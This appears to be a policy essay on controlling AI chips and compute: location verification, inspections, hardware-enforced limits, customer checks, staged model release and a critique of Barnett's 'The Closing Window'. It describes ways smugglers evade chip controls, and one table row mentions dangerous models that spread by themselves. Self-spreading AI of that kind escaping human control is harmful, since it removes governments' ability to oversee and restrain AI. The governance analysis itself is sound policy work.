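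Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software to check the location of AI chips would cost under $1 million to develop, and that its servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is building an opt-in version for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

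The check works only after someone has installed and connected the chip, so it would not reveal a diversion in transit until the chip failed to report. Evaders could also try to tamper with the delay or take over one of the servers, though more servers near likely smuggling routes would make this harder. If a chip stopped responding, investigators would not know where it had gone, but they would know which customer to visit.

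China is likely to object to a legal requirement for location checks on chips. Its regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden controls in the H20 chip, and the requirement would confirm some of their suspicions. That could give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei. This drawback would be smaller if the requirement applied mainly to chips sold in the countries that smugglers use for transit.

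### Inspections and reporting

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the servers' serial numbers with sales records. But prosecutors say the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried serial-number stickers, and that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that the company name its representatives in advance, and that inspectors check their credentials on arrival and make sure the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre. Inspectors can guard against this by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack.

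A more unusual idea is to ask owners to ship a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to bring them back from another country unnoticed. If a customer has diverted half of its chips, a request for five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one that is missing, but if it has diverted only 1 per cent, even a request for 20 has just an 18 per cent chance. Random returns would therefore work best against the large schemes that seem to account for most smuggling.

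All these checks require a list of who should have which chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has no such central register. It also lacks staff and up-to-date technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that to be too little. They suggest that accredited private auditors do much of the checking. Even good inspections find discrepancies only in declared stocks. In the 1980s international nuclear inspectors concentrated on Iraq's declared sites and missed its secret weapons programme.

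Reporting rules would show what the largest companies do with chips they hold legally. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing and publish the share used to make its models more capable. In the paper's example, an agreement to slow down would cut that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that companies could cheat the basic version, for instance by mislabelling work, but think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. The reports would help enforce an agreement among known companies, but they would not help find clusters built with smuggled chips.

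### Limits built into the hardware

A chip could also enforce rules itself. In one design, a second processor in a tamper-resistant case monitors all data entering or leaving the AI chip and counts the chip's operations. The second processor could stop the chip when a licence ran out or a training run grew too large. Unlike a location check, this would let a government control what a chip does wherever it is.

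*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for an international treaty are the least developed. A secure way to count operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. By then, at the sixfold rate, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of well over 1,000. Today's chips, which lack these mechanisms, would be a tiny part of the world's stock but could still be enough to train a model as capable as today's best.

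*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines how rival countries could trust such chips. It suggests testing one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, as a secret training run would require, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. But a thief might need to compromise only one device to copy a model's weights, and inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of testing it. Hardware limits are therefore better suited to preventing large training runs than to keeping weights secret.

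### Identifying customers

Chip sellers, cloud providers and AI companies can check who their customers are. For chip sellers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company records for hidden owners and connections to restricted firms. These searches would stop some front companies from buying chips, but they happen before the sale, so they can't show where a chip goes afterwards.

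Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, so they could issue a warning as the customer's total computing use approached a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic. It was right 95 per cent of the time in tests with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work.

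Customers could get around this by splitting their work, as with the November rule on overseas rental, so providers would have to share records, probably across borders. AI companies have a similar problem with relays, where the verified account holder isn't the real user. Stricter identity checks would raise the price of accounts and might shut out casual users, but well-funded developers could pay more or set up new front companies.

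### Releasing models to trusted users first

A company can at first offer a model only to a short list of trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, instead of trying to exclude bad ones. Evaders then can't buy access through an ordinary relay. They would have to steal the model, find a trusted user willing to share access, or wait for a rival to publish a similar model.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that debating who should have Mythos was pointless because freely available models had nearly caught up. That was premature. According to AISI's evidence, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 appeared more than four months later. Uren was right, though, to cite a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations needed to prepare. A delay of about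 five months helps defenders who use it to repair software, but it does little for hospitals or small firms that are not on the list and cannot install fixes quickly.

The delay also gives governments advance notice. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability about five months after closed ones, tests of today's closed models show roughly how well models that anyone can download will hack in five months.

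### Guarantees for allies

Most of these proposals would make it easier for Washington to cut off friendly countries as well as rivals, and allies have already seen from the June 2026 order how suddenly it can do so. A guarantee of notice and continued access would be meant to keep allies from hedging against a cutoff. It would be hard to make believable, since a later administration could break a promise made in a letter or an executive order.

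A physical commitment would be harder to reverse. The United States made its promise not to degrade GPS more credible by buying satellites without the equipment to do it. The closest equivalent in AI might be to let an allied government keep a copy of a model's weights in its own data centre, though this would give thieves another place to steal them from.

Aarne and Petrie say one possible use of hardware limits is to guarantee sovereignty. They suggest that rival groups of countries each supply part of a chip's security system, so that neither has to trust the other's work. They warn that a country could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict another country's chips. Allies would probably have the same worry if only the United States controlled the system, and some might buy chips elsewhere.

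### The argument of *The Closing Window*

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they decide to do so. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He has in mind an international ban on training runs above a computing threshold. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and inspect one another.

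His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. He says a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors can find the chips used for training much more easily. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove to other countries that every copy is gone, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Governments therefore have to act before anyone trains such a model.

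Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, and judges how far each could be undone.

| Can it be undone? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training, new approaches to AI, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that spread by themselves |
| Difficult | Untracked chips, more chip factories, training across many small clusters, failed limits on research, public dependence on AI, and a changed balance of power |
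| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, refusal of inspections, and weak enforcement |

He adds that nobody can tell in advance which step would be the last, so he recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report on their models, and talking to China.

The evidence supports the central claim that time is limited. If the sixfold annual gains continued, a training run that needs 29,000 H100s today would need only one after just under six years. Reaching that point would take more than nine years with threefold gains and about two and a half with sixtyfold gains. Barnett says controls on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. The trend may not last that long, but a government that began developing secure hardware limits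 now might not have them in wide use before one chip was enough.

Some of Barnett's other assumptions are weaker. He would let people keep using existing models because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. McCandlish says that AI is already doing more of the research into better training methods. If today's best models meet Barnett's definition, part of his window has already closed, and some copies may be impossible to recall. If they don't, governments need a clearer test of when a model does, and Barnett acknowledges that none exists.

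The plan also requires limits on research, because a threshold would otherwise hold for only a few months. Barnett hopes to restrict only work that makes AI more capable in general, and notes that few researchers can advance the frontier. US courts held in the encryption cases that source code is protected speech, so a ban on publishing training methods would probably face a similar challenge. Tracking human researchers would also become less useful if AI systems did research themselves.

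Barnett's recommendations can also work against each other. He wants strict controls on chipmaking equipment, but also enough trust between the United States and China for each to inspect the other's data centres. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust, so the two aims can be compatible. But those inspections were part of an agreement that bound both sides, while the chip controls are meant to keep China behind. If the controls push China to build its own complete chip industry, inspectors will also have more factories to watch.

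Barnett says his measures would cost relatively little today. That is plausible for a chip register or better enforcement against smuggling, which would be useful even if governments never wanted to halt AI development. It is less convincing for his proposal to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from large data centres instead. Renting would keep chips where governments can find them, but would leave small companies and countries more dependent on providers that a foreign government could order to cut them off.
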